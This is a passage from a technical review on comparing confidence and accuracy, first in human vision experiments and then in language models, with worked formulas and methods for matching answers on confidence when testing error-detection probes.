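Sharvashidze and colleagues speculate that people trust whichever part of their vision suits the task. Judging a slight tilt takes fine detail, while recognizing a beach takes only a broad impression. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in several other ways. The photographs extended only 11.4 degrees from where people were looking, not as far out as the striped patches, and people judging the photographs chose among four answers instead of two.

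The biggest problem is that people could see more of the photograph in one condition than in the other. At 50% correct, the area visible through the window was about a quarter of the area visible in the ring, and seeing more of a picture might make people more confident whether or not it helps them. After allowing for size, people did better on the photographs they chose than on those they didn't, so they weren't going by size alone, but a larger visible area could still have raised their confidence in general. Sharvashidze and colleagues reply that peripheral vision is good at scenes because it covers a wide area, so equating the area would remove what they wanted to study. This is reasonable for a study of how people use peripheral vision, but it leaves the source of the extra confidence unclear.

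Findings on confidence in peripheral vision conflict. Rahnev cites a 2024 experiment in which confidence tracked accuracy between 10 and 40 degrees from the center. In 2018, Odegaard and colleagues reported overconfidence for peripheral patches crowded by neighboring ones. Accuracy differed between their crowded and uncrowded conditions, so they compared only the wrong answers, which has the same weakness as comparing only the correct ones. Toscani and colleagues still found underconfidence when they analyzed only the wrong answers in their own data: students preferred a wrong central judgment 51% of the time and a wrong peripheral one 25% of the time. Analyzing only wrong answers therefore doesn't explain why the two studies' results differ, though the crowding might.

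### What a relative choice leaves unresolved

In a forced choice, people pick which of two decisions they are more confident in, so a general tendency to give high ratings doesn't affect their choice. Neither does a lapse in alertness that affects both decisions equally. People also don't have to remember what each point on a rating scale means.

The model of Mamassian and de Gardelle shows what this costs. In its simplest form, with no extra noise in the confidence judgment, confidence follows the size of

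w = β × s / σ

where s is the evidence, σ is its noise, and β is 1 for someone who judges their own noise correctly and above 1 for someone who underestimates it. If β is 1 on task A and 2 on task B, the person will be about equally confident when the signal-to-noise ratio is 2 on A and 1 on B, which means 98% accuracy on A and 84% on B. But doubling β on both tasks doesn't change a single choice. Forced choice can show that someone is overconfident on one task relative to another, but a person with a point of equal confidence of zero could still be badly overconfident on both.

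Some people consistently favor the first or the second decision. Experimenters can balance the order of the conditions so that this preference doesn't benefit either condition, and they can also test for it. *Confidence in incomplete visual search* tested for it and found none. People also have to remember how confident they were in the first decision while making the second.

Comparing confidence across conditions may be harder than comparing it within one. In another experiment by Toscani and colleagues, eight students compared their confidence in judgments about two central patches, two peripheral patches, or one of each. Their choices distinguished good peripheral judgments from poor ones less well when the other patch was central. This was the only pairwise difference that was statistically significant in such a small sample, but it suggests that people don't use exactly the same confidence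 scale for central and peripheral vision.

Accuracy can also differ at equal confidence because people's perception is wrong, even if their sense of how reliable it is isn't. Mamassian and de Gardelle point out that someone fooled by a visual illusion can give the same wrong answer every time and reasonably feel sure of what they see. They therefore define confidence as a person's estimate of how likely they are to make the same decision again, which may differ from the chance that the decision is right. If only one of two conditions contains an illusion, people could be equally confident in both but less accurate in the one with the illusion.

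### Betting against a blank

Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, used the same kind of choice, the betting task from the previous section, to test for blindsight in healthy people. Only one of the two intervals contained a patch, shown between masks, and blank frames replaced the patch in the other. The experimenters told the nine participants that both intervals contained a patch. The results were similar when three of them repeated the task knowing that one interval was blank and receiving feedback on their bets.

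In the interval without a patch, people can only guess the tilt, so they can't be expected to do better than 50%. If they did better than that on the real patch but bet on the two intervals equally often, their confidence would be equal and their accuracy different. Peters and Lau would count this as performance without awareness, because judging the patch would feel no different from guessing when there was no patch. They found no sign of it, since as soon as people judged the tilt better than chance, they also bet on the interval with the patch more than half the time.

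At 75% accuracy in judging the patch's tilt, people bet on the patch over the blank interval only 68.6% of the time. This gap need not mean that awareness lagged behind performance, because Peters and Lau found the same gap in a model of an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of noisy evidence. Noise in only one interval affects the tilt judgment, but noise in both affects the bet, and the blank interval sometimes produces stronger evidence than the patch by chance. Equal percentages on the two tasks are therefore the wrong standard for deciding whether confidence matches accuracy.

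They also degraded the model's bets to imitate a partial loss of awareness. Without degradation, the model explained an average of 56.5% of the variance in people's behavior. This fell to 56.3%, 55.5% and 53.9% as the degradation increased. The decline was statistically reliable, but the smallest amount of degradation hardly changed the fit, so the experiment is better evidence against a large loss of awareness than against a slight one.

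Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2024), in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, review the objection that a person might also notice that something appeared in one interval, and bet on it, without being aware of its tilt. Peters and Lau partly answer this. When people got the tilt wrong, they bet on the patch only about half the time, even at high contrast, so they weren't simply picking the interval that contained something.

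Newer versions of the task show a stimulus in both intervals but leave the feature that people have to judge out of one of them. *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets* reports a test that used pairs of lines, one shifted slightly sideways from the other. When the lines appeared for about a millisecond, there were some signs that people could judge the direction of the shift without being aware of it, but the researchers did not consider the evidence conclusive. Masking experiments have also given mixed results. Kiefer and Kammer (2024), in *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness*, describe some in which reported awareness lagged behind accuracy and others in which the two rose together.

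Peters and Lau suggest that comparing subjective reports and accuracy between two conditions may be simpler than modeling an ideal observer. Maniscalco and Peters (2025) similarly argue for relating subjective experience directly to task performance, instead of relating each to the stimulus separately. Plotting a curve of confidence against accuracy for each condition shows both how much confidence differs at equal accuracy and how much accuracy differs at equal confidence.

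### A common scale for a language model

Confidence values from a language model can also mean different things in different conditions. A probability of 0.5 for the chosen answer is at chance when there are two options but well above chance when there are four. A stated confidence of 80% might reflect less underlying confidence when the prompt encourages the model to sound sure. If an experimenter matched groups of answers on these numbers, the model's underlying confidence could still differ between the groups, and a probe could tell the groups apart without detecting anything about accuracy.

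A given confidence value has to reflect the same degree of confidence in both conditions, but the scale doesn't have to be calibrated to accuracy. Calibrating confidence separately in each condition would remove the difference in accuracy that the experimenter wants to study.

An experimenter could borrow the forced choice by showing a model two of its own answers, one from each condition, and asking which is more likely to be right. Showing each pair in both orders would cancel out any preference for the answer that comes first. The experimenter could then vary question difficulty until the model chose answers from the two conditions equally often, and check whether the probe's scores differed along with accuracy. This would equate the model's stated preferences only on average, and might not equate its output confidence.

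## Choosing measures of accuracy and confidence for a language model

An experimenter can compute a language model's confidence from its token probabilities, ask the model to state it, or count how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. These measures often disagree, so groups of answers matched on one can differ on another. The experimenter also has to choose whether to measure accuracy by whether a single answer was right or by how often the model gets that question right.

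### Multiple-choice answers

For every token it could produce next, a model computes a raw score called a logit. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities, and for a multiple-choice question the experimenter can apply it to the option letters alone:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of option i and the sum runs over all the options. The probability of the chosen answer is usually the largest of these. Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, also allowed for letters that can appear in several forms, such as "B" and "b", by using the most probable form of each.

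Some researchers instead use the letter's probability among all possible tokens, which falls when the model might start its reply with something else, such as "The". *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the two versions on five small models using expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Switching versions changed ECE by 0.149 on average, and in the most extreme case from 0.891 to 0.066. If two prompts lead a model to format its replies differently, the unnormalized version can make that look like a difference in confidence.

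The probability a language model gives its chosen answer tends to be close to 1. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found that larger models put almost all the probability on a single option. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, often saw the same in models trained to follow instructions.

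Unlike probability, the logit difference (the chosen option's logit minus the runner-up's) has no upper limit. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two options' probabilities. With two options, a logit difference of 5 corresponds to a probability of 0.993 and a difference of 10 to 0.99995, so two answers can have very different logit differences but nearly identical probabilities. With more than two options, the logit difference doesn't reflect the options ranked below the runner-up.

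Entropy takes in all the options, but it bunches up near zero when the probabilities bunch up near 1. It also ignores which option the model picked, so if the experimenter samples answers at random, an unlikely answer gets the same entropy as a likely one. These two answers show how the three measures can conflict:

| Probabilities of the four options | Chosen answer | Logit difference | Entropy |
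|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 1.01 |
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.22 |

The model gives both answers a probability of 0.5. It is more confident in the second if confidence is measured by logit difference, because the next most likely answer has a lower probability, but less confident if it is measured by entropy, because the remaining probability is more spread out.

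None of these measures captures positive evidence. When experimenters strengthened both of two opposing patterns, people became more confident. The analogous change in a language model is to add the same amount to every logit, but this leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so output confidence would not change either.

### Written answers and repeated samples

When an answer has several tokens, multiplying their probabilities penalizes longer answers. Researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which for n tokens is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

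This score depends heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five models on four datasets and computed each answer's probability after different prompts. The original prompt had asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The score averaged 0.732 after that prompt and 0.149 after the question alone. The ranking of the answers also changed, and AUROC was 0.757 after the original prompt, compared with 0.568 after the question alone. Most of that difference came from telling the model to give only a short guess, and asking for a probability added little. This is probably because a model given only the question would often reply in a full sentence, which makes a name by itself an improbable reply. It is safest to compute the score under the prompt that produced the answer.

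The geometric mean also treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, which splits the probability between them. Sampling avoids this. The experimenter has the model answer the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and counts the share that agree with the original answer. Semantic entropy is a related measure of how spread out the groups are. Zhang and colleagues computed it from five samples as

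SE = −(1/G) Σ log P(g)

where G is the number of groups and P(g) is the total probability of the sampled answers in group g.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that agreement is a coarse measure when there are few samples. With three extra samples, it can take only four values. A model that gives a certain answer 80% of the time will repeat it in all three about half the time, so answers with unanimous support can still differ considerably in confidence. Wrong answers can also have unanimous support. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and found unanimous support for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

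### Stated confidence

Verbal confidence is the easiest measure to collect, but the result depends on how the experimenter asks. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three ways: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero. The researchers had decided beforehand that rank correlations of at least 0.60 would show that the three formats measured the same thing, but the correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25.

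Stated confidence numbers cluster even more than probabilities do. In the 0 to 100 format, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. Yet the models declined to answer 26.8% of those same questions. Under that scoring, answering has a higher expected score than declining whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) likewise reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

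One remedy is to use the probabilities of the digits the model could have written. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model continue from "0." and computes

c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

over the digits d from 0 to 9. A model certain to write 9 gets 0.95, while one that puts 60% on 9 and 40% on 8 gets 0.91, though both would most likely write 0.9. Another option is P(True), for which the experimenter shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and takes the probability of "true".

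Sometimes a model fails to give a usable number. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's experiment, Mistral-7B failed less than 5% of the time on three of five tasks under one wording, but much more often under other wordings. If an experimenter drops the unusable replies, the remaining answers may not represent the condition.

### How far the measures disagree

Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with the probability of the chosen option across 30 models and eight tasks. Within a setting, the correlation across questions averaged only 0.135. When they first averaged each measure within each setting, the correlation across settings was 0.48, so averages make the two measures look much more closely related than they are for individual answers. Ghosh and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.086 between stated confidence and a probe's predictions of whether a model's sampled answers would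 disagree. Kumar and colleagues reported a stronger relationship in 2024, with an average rank correlation of 0.42 for GPT-4.

Ceiling effects explain some of this, since scores that hardly vary tend to correlate weakly with other measures. But the measures may also track different things. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether stated confidence is just a readout of token probabilities or a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Research summarized in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* suggests that it is more than a readout, because activations near the answer explained variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

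Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, shows that whether a model seems more or less confident at roughly equal accuracy can depend on the measure of confidence. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, then answered them again when the user asked it to. Accuracy was 59.5% the first time and 57.0% the second. The model's stated confidence fell by 0.10, the probability of its answers rose by 0.14, and P(True) barely changed (up 0.007). Tran attributes the rise in probability to how fluently the model repeats itself. The measures also disagreed in the other models, though not in exactly the same pattern.

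In the same data, comparing the probe only with a weak measure of confidence would overstate the evidence that it detects something besides confidence. For the first answers, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.848 on questions it had not been trained on, compared with 0.564 for stated confidence. But the probability of the answer and P(True) both reached 0.852.

No single measure is always best. After the user argued for a wrong answer, the AUROC of Qwen's answer probabilities fell to 0.630, while the AUROC of its stated confidence rose to 0.729. On Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions, stated confidence scored 0.956 and 0.937 for the two models and agreement only 0.765 and 0.790, though these figures are imprecise because there were so few errors. The best measure can also depend on what it has to predict. Tran cites an abstention study by Kumaran in which stated confidence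 was better at predicting whether a model would commit to an answer than whether the answer was right.

For testing an error probe, the best measure to match on is the one that best predicts correctness in the experiment's data. The experimenter can then check whether the groups also match on the other measures. A better-calibrated measure can still predict correctness less well. Among 842 questions in Ghosh and colleagues' study, stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error than agreement after they calibrated both (0.037 against 0.070). But accuracy varied about twice as much across levels of agreement as across levels of stated confidence, so agreement separated right answers from wrong ones better.

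### Changing confidence with a temperature

Temperature scaling is the standard way to improve calibration without retraining the model. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that it often worked better than more complicated methods. It divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and one below 1 concentrates it. Researchers usually choose T by setting aside some questions with known answers and finding the value that minimizes the average of −log p for the correct option (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*).

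Dividing the logits by a positive temperature T doesn't change which one is largest, so the model gives the same answers with the same accuracy. With two options, the probability of the chosen answer is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)), which rises with the logit difference Δ. The order of questions by confidence therefore stays the same, and so does AUROC. At T = 5, the earlier probabilities of 0.993 and 0.99995 become 0.73 and 0.88, which are easier to tell apart but carry no new information.

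With three or more answer options, changing the temperature can change the order of questions ranked by confidence. In an example from *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), a classifier gives one image probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and another 0.40 and three of 0.20, so it is more confident about the first. At T = 0.3, its confidence is 0.594 for the first image and 0.771 for the second. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) argues that such reversals affect few inputs. Temperature matters more when confidence is measured by agreement across samples, because it changes which answers the model produces. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that a fitted temperature improved both the calibration of sampling-based confidence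 and its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Changing the temperature can also undo a match between average confidences. Suppose a model answers two-option questions in two conditions. In the first, its confidence is always 0.7. In the second, it is 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half. Both conditions average 0.7, but at T = 0.5 the first averages 0.84 and the second 0.74. When there are two options, individual answers with equal confidence stay equal at any temperature, which is another reason to match answers one by one.

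### One answer or a success rate

A single right answer can be a lucky guess. Researchers can estimate performance capacity better by presenting the same item several times, with changes that shouldn't matter, and calculating the share of right answers, called the item's success rate. For example, if a four-option item is presented four times, with the correct option in a different position each time, a model that always picks the first option will be right once. A model that guesses at random will be right all four times on only about one item in 256.

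Four presentations still give only a rough estimate. A model with a 75% chance of being right each time will get all four right about 32% of the time.

Wording can matter as much as position. Karmakar and Chatterjee varied the prompt in four ways on ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark. The gap between the best and worst accuracy was 5 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 37 percentage points for Gemma-3-4B. Gemma's answers to at least 37% of the questions therefore switched between right and wrong depending on the prompt.

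Reshuffling the options and paraphrasing the question, while taking the model's most probable answer each time, separates accuracy from confidence better than sampling repeatedly from an unchanged prompt. If the model answers with a single letter, its success rate over many samples is just the probability it gives to the correct option. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 is right every time if it always picks its most probable answer, but only 60% of the time if it samples. Matching two conditions on sampled success rates would therefore partly match them on confidence too, but the performance-matched design needs confidence to differ.

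An error probe needs labels for whether each answer is correct and for how often the model gets that item right. A wrong answer looks like a slip if the model gets the item right 90% of the time, and like ignorance if it gets the item right 10% of the time. A probe that detects only difficulty would score those two errors very differently.

The scoring method can also create a difference in accuracy between conditions. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked models to reason before answering but scored only the first character of the reply, accuracy on ARC-Challenge averaged 14%. Scoring the same replies by their final answers raised it to between 76% and 81%.

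### Which conditions can match

Whether two conditions can match on accuracy or confidence depends on how overconfident the model is in each. Define overconfidence as mean confidence minus accuracy. Then accuracy equals confidence minus overconfidence in every condition, and subtracting condition B from condition A gives

accuracy(A) − accuracy(B) = [confidence(A) − confidence(B)] − [overconfidence(A) − overconfidence(B)]

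Overconfidence here is confidence minus accuracy. In a performance-matched design, accuracy is the same in both conditions, so the whole difference in confidence is a difference in overconfidence. In a confidence-matched design, confidence is the same in both conditions, so the condition with higher accuracy has lower overconfidence by the same amount. If a model is calibrated in both conditions, its overconfidence is zero in each, and any difference in accuracy comes with an equal difference in confidence. Such a model can't be used for either design, because each requires one measure to differ while the other is matched.

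The first pair of conditions below is invented. The second comes from *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), in which Ferdous asked a small model to identify food in 100 photographs, first clear and then severely darkened with added noise.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Prompt B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
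| Clear photographs | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.09 |
| Dark photographs | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

Confidence and overconfidence both differ by 0.13 between the two prompts. From the clear to the dark photographs, accuracy falls by 0.77 and stated confidence by 0.03, so overconfidence rises by 0.74. The average probability of the answer tokens falls by 0.06, so the clear and dark conditions are nearly matched on confidence by either measure. A probe could still tell the conditions apart by how dark the photographs are.

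Kim and Kang's results also fit the identity. They scored the same answers after both prompts, so accuracy could not differ, and the rise in average confidence from 0.149 to 0.732 was entirely a rise in overconfidence. But this isn't a performance-matched design, because they supplied the answers after the bare question instead of letting the model write its own. The model's performance capacity under that prompt could therefore be different.

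Two conditions may match on one measure of confidence but not on another, because overconfidence depends on the measure. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests on MMLU-Pro, a hard benchmark with ten options per question, the models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. The identity also requires a measure on the same 0 to 1 scale as accuracy, so it doesn't apply directly to logit differences or entropy.

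Recalibrating each condition separately would spoil either design. Mattei and Loureiro's method chooses the temperature at which mean confidence equals accuracy, so applying it to each condition would set overconfidence to zero in both. Using a single temperature for both conditions leaves the miscalibration in place and can increase it. Ferdous fitted a temperature of 0.5 on clear photographs, which reduced ECE on them from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it on dark ones from 0.650 to 0.756.

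Researchers who study human metacognition sometimes use meta-d′ instead of matching accuracy. Meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal observer would need for its confidence ratings to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the participant's ratings do. Dividing meta-d′ by the participant's actual d′ gives a metacognition score that accounts for how well they did the task. This corrects a behavioral score but doesn't change the model's activations. If a model is 90% accurate in one condition and 60% in another, a probe can still pick up any internal differences that result from the difference in accuracy.

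## Equating confidence by binning or pairing a model's answers

A researcher who already has a model's answers can match the right and wrong ones on confidence without writing new prompts. They can sort the answers into confidence bins, pair each wrong answer with a right one of similar confidence, or weight the answers so that both groups have the same distribution of confidence.

Rubin (2001) discusses these three methods for observational studies and recommends using them without looking at any outcomes, so that repeated attempts to balance the groups can't bias the result. The outcome for a probe is its score, so the researcher should choose the bins, distances and weights before seeing that score.

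### Sorting answers into bins

Binning takes four steps:

1. Put the questions to the model, and record how confident each answer is and whether it is right.
2. Cut the confidence scale into bins.
3. Within each bin, compute the probe's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.
4. Average the bins' AUROCs using stated weights that add up to 1.

The choice of weights can change the result. The calibrated model in the first section gave 90 right and 10 wrong answers at a confidence of 0.9, and 60 right and 40 wrong answers at 0.6. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.80 in the confident bin and 0.60 in the uncertain one:

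| Weights | Confident bin | Uncertain bin | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| By number of wrong answers | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| By number of right-wrong pairs | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Weighting each bin's AUROC by its number of wrong answers measures how well the probe picks out the errors this model makes. *ROCnReg* (2020) describes the same rule for medical tests, where Janes and Pepe (2009) proposed averaging a test's accuracy over a characteristic such as age, weighted by how common each age is among patients with the disease. Weighting by the number of pairs gives little influence to bins with few errors, where the AUROC is least precise.

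An average can also hide a large difference between bins. When a medical test's accuracy varies with a patient characteristic, *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) recommends mainly reporting separate results for different values of that characteristic. Here, that means reporting the bin values of 0.80 and 0.60 as well as the average.

Computing one AUROC over the answers from all bins would undo the matching, because it compares right answers in one bin with wrong answers in another. Such comparisons allowed the probe in the first section to reach 0.70 by detecting only confidence. Pooling can also make a good probe look worse. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) gives a case in which a characteristic shifts everyone's test scores without changing how well the test works, and pooling underestimates the test's accuracy.

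### How much confidence leaks through a bin

To see how much the remaining variation in confidence inside a bin can help a probe, draw two answers at random from one bin and call their confidences a and b, with a the higher. If the model is calibrated, the chance that only the more confident answer is right is a(1 − b), and the chance that only the less confident one is right is b(1 − a). The first chance is larger by a − b. The AUROC of a probe that reads only confidence is the chance that the more confident answer is the right one, given that exactly one is right:

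AUROC = 1/2 + mean(a − b) / (2 × mean(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)))

Now suppose confidence is spread evenly over a bin with midpoint m and half-width h. Two random values from the bin differ by 2h/3 on average, and the mean of a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) is 2m(1 − m). Substituting these gives

AUROC = 1/2 + h / (6m(1 − m))

| Bin | AUROC from confidence alone |
|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 to 0.71 | 0.51 |
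| 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.67 |

Narrowing the bin works well around a confidence of 0.7 but hardly helps near 1. When a bin runs up to 1, h equals 1 − m and the formula becomes 1/2 + 1/(6m), which can't fall below 0.67 however narrow the bin is. An answer with a confidence of 0.999 is a tenth as likely to be wrong as one with 0.99, so even tiny differences in confidence near 1 are informative.

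Most of a language model's answers often fall in the top confidence bin. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) sorts 1,800 pairs of questions by the probability Qwen2.5-7B gave its answer to the second question. That probability was 0.99 or higher in 1,470 of the pairs.

Cutting the bins on the log odds scale, log(c/(1 − c)), where c is the confidence, solves this problem. With two answer options, this is the logit difference from the previous section. A narrow bin of width δ on this scale, with midpoint m in probability, has a half-width of about m(1 − m)δ/2 in probability, so confidence alone scores about 1/2 + δ/12 anywhere on the scale. Keeping that score below 0.51 requires δ to be under about 0.12. A bin starting at 0.69 can then extend to 0.715, but one starting at 0.99 has to end at about 0.991.

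If the model isn't calibrated, the amount of leakage depends on how steeply accuracy rises with confidence. If accuracy is q at the bin's midpoint and rises linearly with slope s, the same derivation gives a score of 1/2 + sh/(6q(1 − q)) for confidence alone. For an overconfident model whose accuracy rises only from 65% to 70% between confidences of 0.9 and 1, the score is 0.52, much less than the 0.68 in the table.

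The researcher can check whether binning has equated confidence by computing the AUROC of the confidence score itself in each bin, which should be close to 0.5. If it is 0.58, a probe that also scores 0.58 in that bin may be detecting only confidence, and the bin should be narrower. Brain imaging researchers use a similar check. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* corrects for sex and recruitment site in three ways, and each time tests whether sex or site still predicts the label.

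### Pairing and reweighting

To pair answers, the researcher takes a wrong answer, finds the unpaired right answer closest to it in confidence, and keeps the pair if their confidence differs by no more than a set maximum, called a caliper. After doing this for every wrong answer, the researcher counts how often the probe gives the higher error score to the wrong answer in a pair. A probe that detects nothing would do so half the time.

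Calipers, like bins, should be set in log odds. If a calibrated model gives two answers and exactly one is right, the more confident one is right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the difference in their log odds. This probability is 52% for confidences of 0.69 and 0.71 but 75% for 0.97 and 0.99, although both pairs differ by 0.02.

*Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching* reports Cochran and Rubin's finding that, when the outcome depends linearly on the confounding variable, a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations removed 99% of the bias, 0.6 removed 89% and 1.0 removed 74%. A probe's score might not depend linearly on confidence, so these figures are only a starting point. The researcher should still check that the right answer has the higher confidence in about half of the pairs.

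Pairing needs no bin edges, and it works well when errors are scarce and right answers are plentiful. But it discards every error without a close enough match, and usually most of the right answers. The result can also depend on the order in which errors are matched. *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores* cites a comparison by Austin in which four matching orders performed almost equally well, but warns that a random order lets researchers try different random seeds and keep the result they like.

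Discarding cases can inflate a classifier's score. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size. When they dropped people until brain size no longer differed between men and women, the classifier did better than it should have. Their simulations suggest that this method tends to drop the cases hardest to classify. They preferred to use regression to remove whatever brain size could predict in the scan data, refitting the regression each time they trained the classifier. Researchers can use both methods on a language model. If pairing gives a much higher score than binning the same answers, the selection of cases may be one reason.

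Reweighting keeps every answer. It gives each right answer a weight equal to the number of wrong answers at the same confidence divided by the number of right answers at that confidence. In the earlier example, the 90 right answers at 0.9 get a weight of 1/9 each and the 60 at 0.6 get 2/3 each. The weighted right answers then total 10 at 0.9 and 40 at 0.6, the same as the wrong answers.

Reweighting can give a few answers a lot of influence. If a model is right only 5% of the time at some level of confidence, each right answer there counts 19 times. A reweighted AUROC also still compares answers across confidence levels. Suppose a probe separates right from wrong perfectly at each level, but its scores depend so heavily on confidence that those at the two levels never overlap. In this example, 68% of the weighted comparisons are within a level, and the probe gets them all right. It gets only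 half of the other 32% right, so its AUROC is 0.84 instead of 1.

When a model has made hundreds of errors, narrow bins are the best default because they avoid comparing answers across confidence levels and show at which levels the probe works. Pairing is more useful when there are too few errors to fill the bins.

### A single bin of unanimous answers

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested probes in a single bin at the top of the confidence scale. Three models answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA, a benchmark that requires calculations from company filings. Wang measured confidence by sampling eight more answers to each question, and called an answer confident if all eight agreed with the original.

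Wang then compared a probe with the models' token probabilities and P(True). These are the AUROCs among confident answers:

| | Confident errors | Best single confidence measure | Fitted combination of measures | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,137 | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 329 | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 861 | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.755 |

Among unanimous answers, the other confidence measures still scored above 0.5, so unanimous agreement did not fully equate confidence. This makes the fitted combination a fairer baseline for the probe than chance. The probe outscored the combination by 0.109 to 0.161, and the 95% intervals excluded zero for all three models. Among answers that were not unanimous, the probe's lead was smaller, and the intervals for Llama and Gemma included zero.

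To save computing time, Wang resampled every wrong answer but only 1,500 right ones per model. Errors therefore made up 45% of the confident Qwen answers in the sample. Weighting each right answer by the inverse of its chance of selection restores the true share of about 23%. The AUROC doesn't need this correction because it doesn't depend on the ratio of right to wrong answers.

These results are good evidence that the probe picks up something the measured confidence leaves out. This could be a sign of error, a difference in the content of the answers, or confidence that the measures failed to capture.

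### When matched answers differ in content

Right and wrong answers with equal confidence often come from different kinds of questions. Suppose a model gives 600 confident answers to fair questions and gets 95% of them right, and 60 equally confident answers to misleading questions and gets 20% of them right:

| Confident answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fair questions | 570 | 30 |
| Misleading questions | 12 | 48 |

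Misleading questions account for 12 of the 582 right answers (2%) and 48 of the 78 wrong ones (62%). A probe that detects only whether a question is misleading would have an AUROC of 1/2 + (0.62 − 0.02)/2, or 0.80. It would not distinguish right from wrong among the 60 answers to misleading questions, and matching more closely on confidence would not lower its AUROC.

Something similar could happen with real models. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) divides confident errors into confabulations and semantic illusions, and predicts that detection methods will work better on one than on the other. In psychology, the standard example of a semantic illusion is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People say two, even though they know it was Noah.

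Confident errors can also differ in content from right answers because some are refusals. In Wang's data, 4% to 11% of the confident errors were refusals, such as a statement that the filing doesn't provide the figure. The Qwen probe separated these from right answers with an AUROC of 0.98, but it might have detected only that they were refusals. Removing them changed the probe's lead over the best single confidence measure by only about 0.01, so refusals don't explain that lead.

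Wang also trained a probe on a copy of Qwen with random weights. The probe still reached 0.625 across all the answers in an 800-question pilot, by using surface features of the text. Some of what a probe detects in the trained model could therefore be these same features.

Researchers often compare easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training data ends. The model usually gets the first kind right and the second kind wrong, so a probe can predict correctness by recognizing recent dates. To address this confound, Kazei (2026) built a set of 784 questions for *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. The set also includes obscure questions about older events, such as who won the 1968 Oscar for best actor, which the model often gets wrong.

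Kazei then compared each probe with the best of four predictors that used only features of the question. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better on the whole set and 2.5 points worse on the obscure questions, but both differences were within the variation between test runs. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe was 21 to 25 points better on two trivia benchmarks. Kazei didn't match answers on confidence, but the same comparison can be made within a confidence bin.

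### Matching the content

The most direct remedy is to match on topic and question type as well as confidence. In the example above, the researcher would compare the 48 wrong answers with the 12 right ones among the misleading questions, and the 30 wrong answers with the 570 right ones among the fair questions. The probe that detects misleading questions would then score 0.5 in both comparisons.

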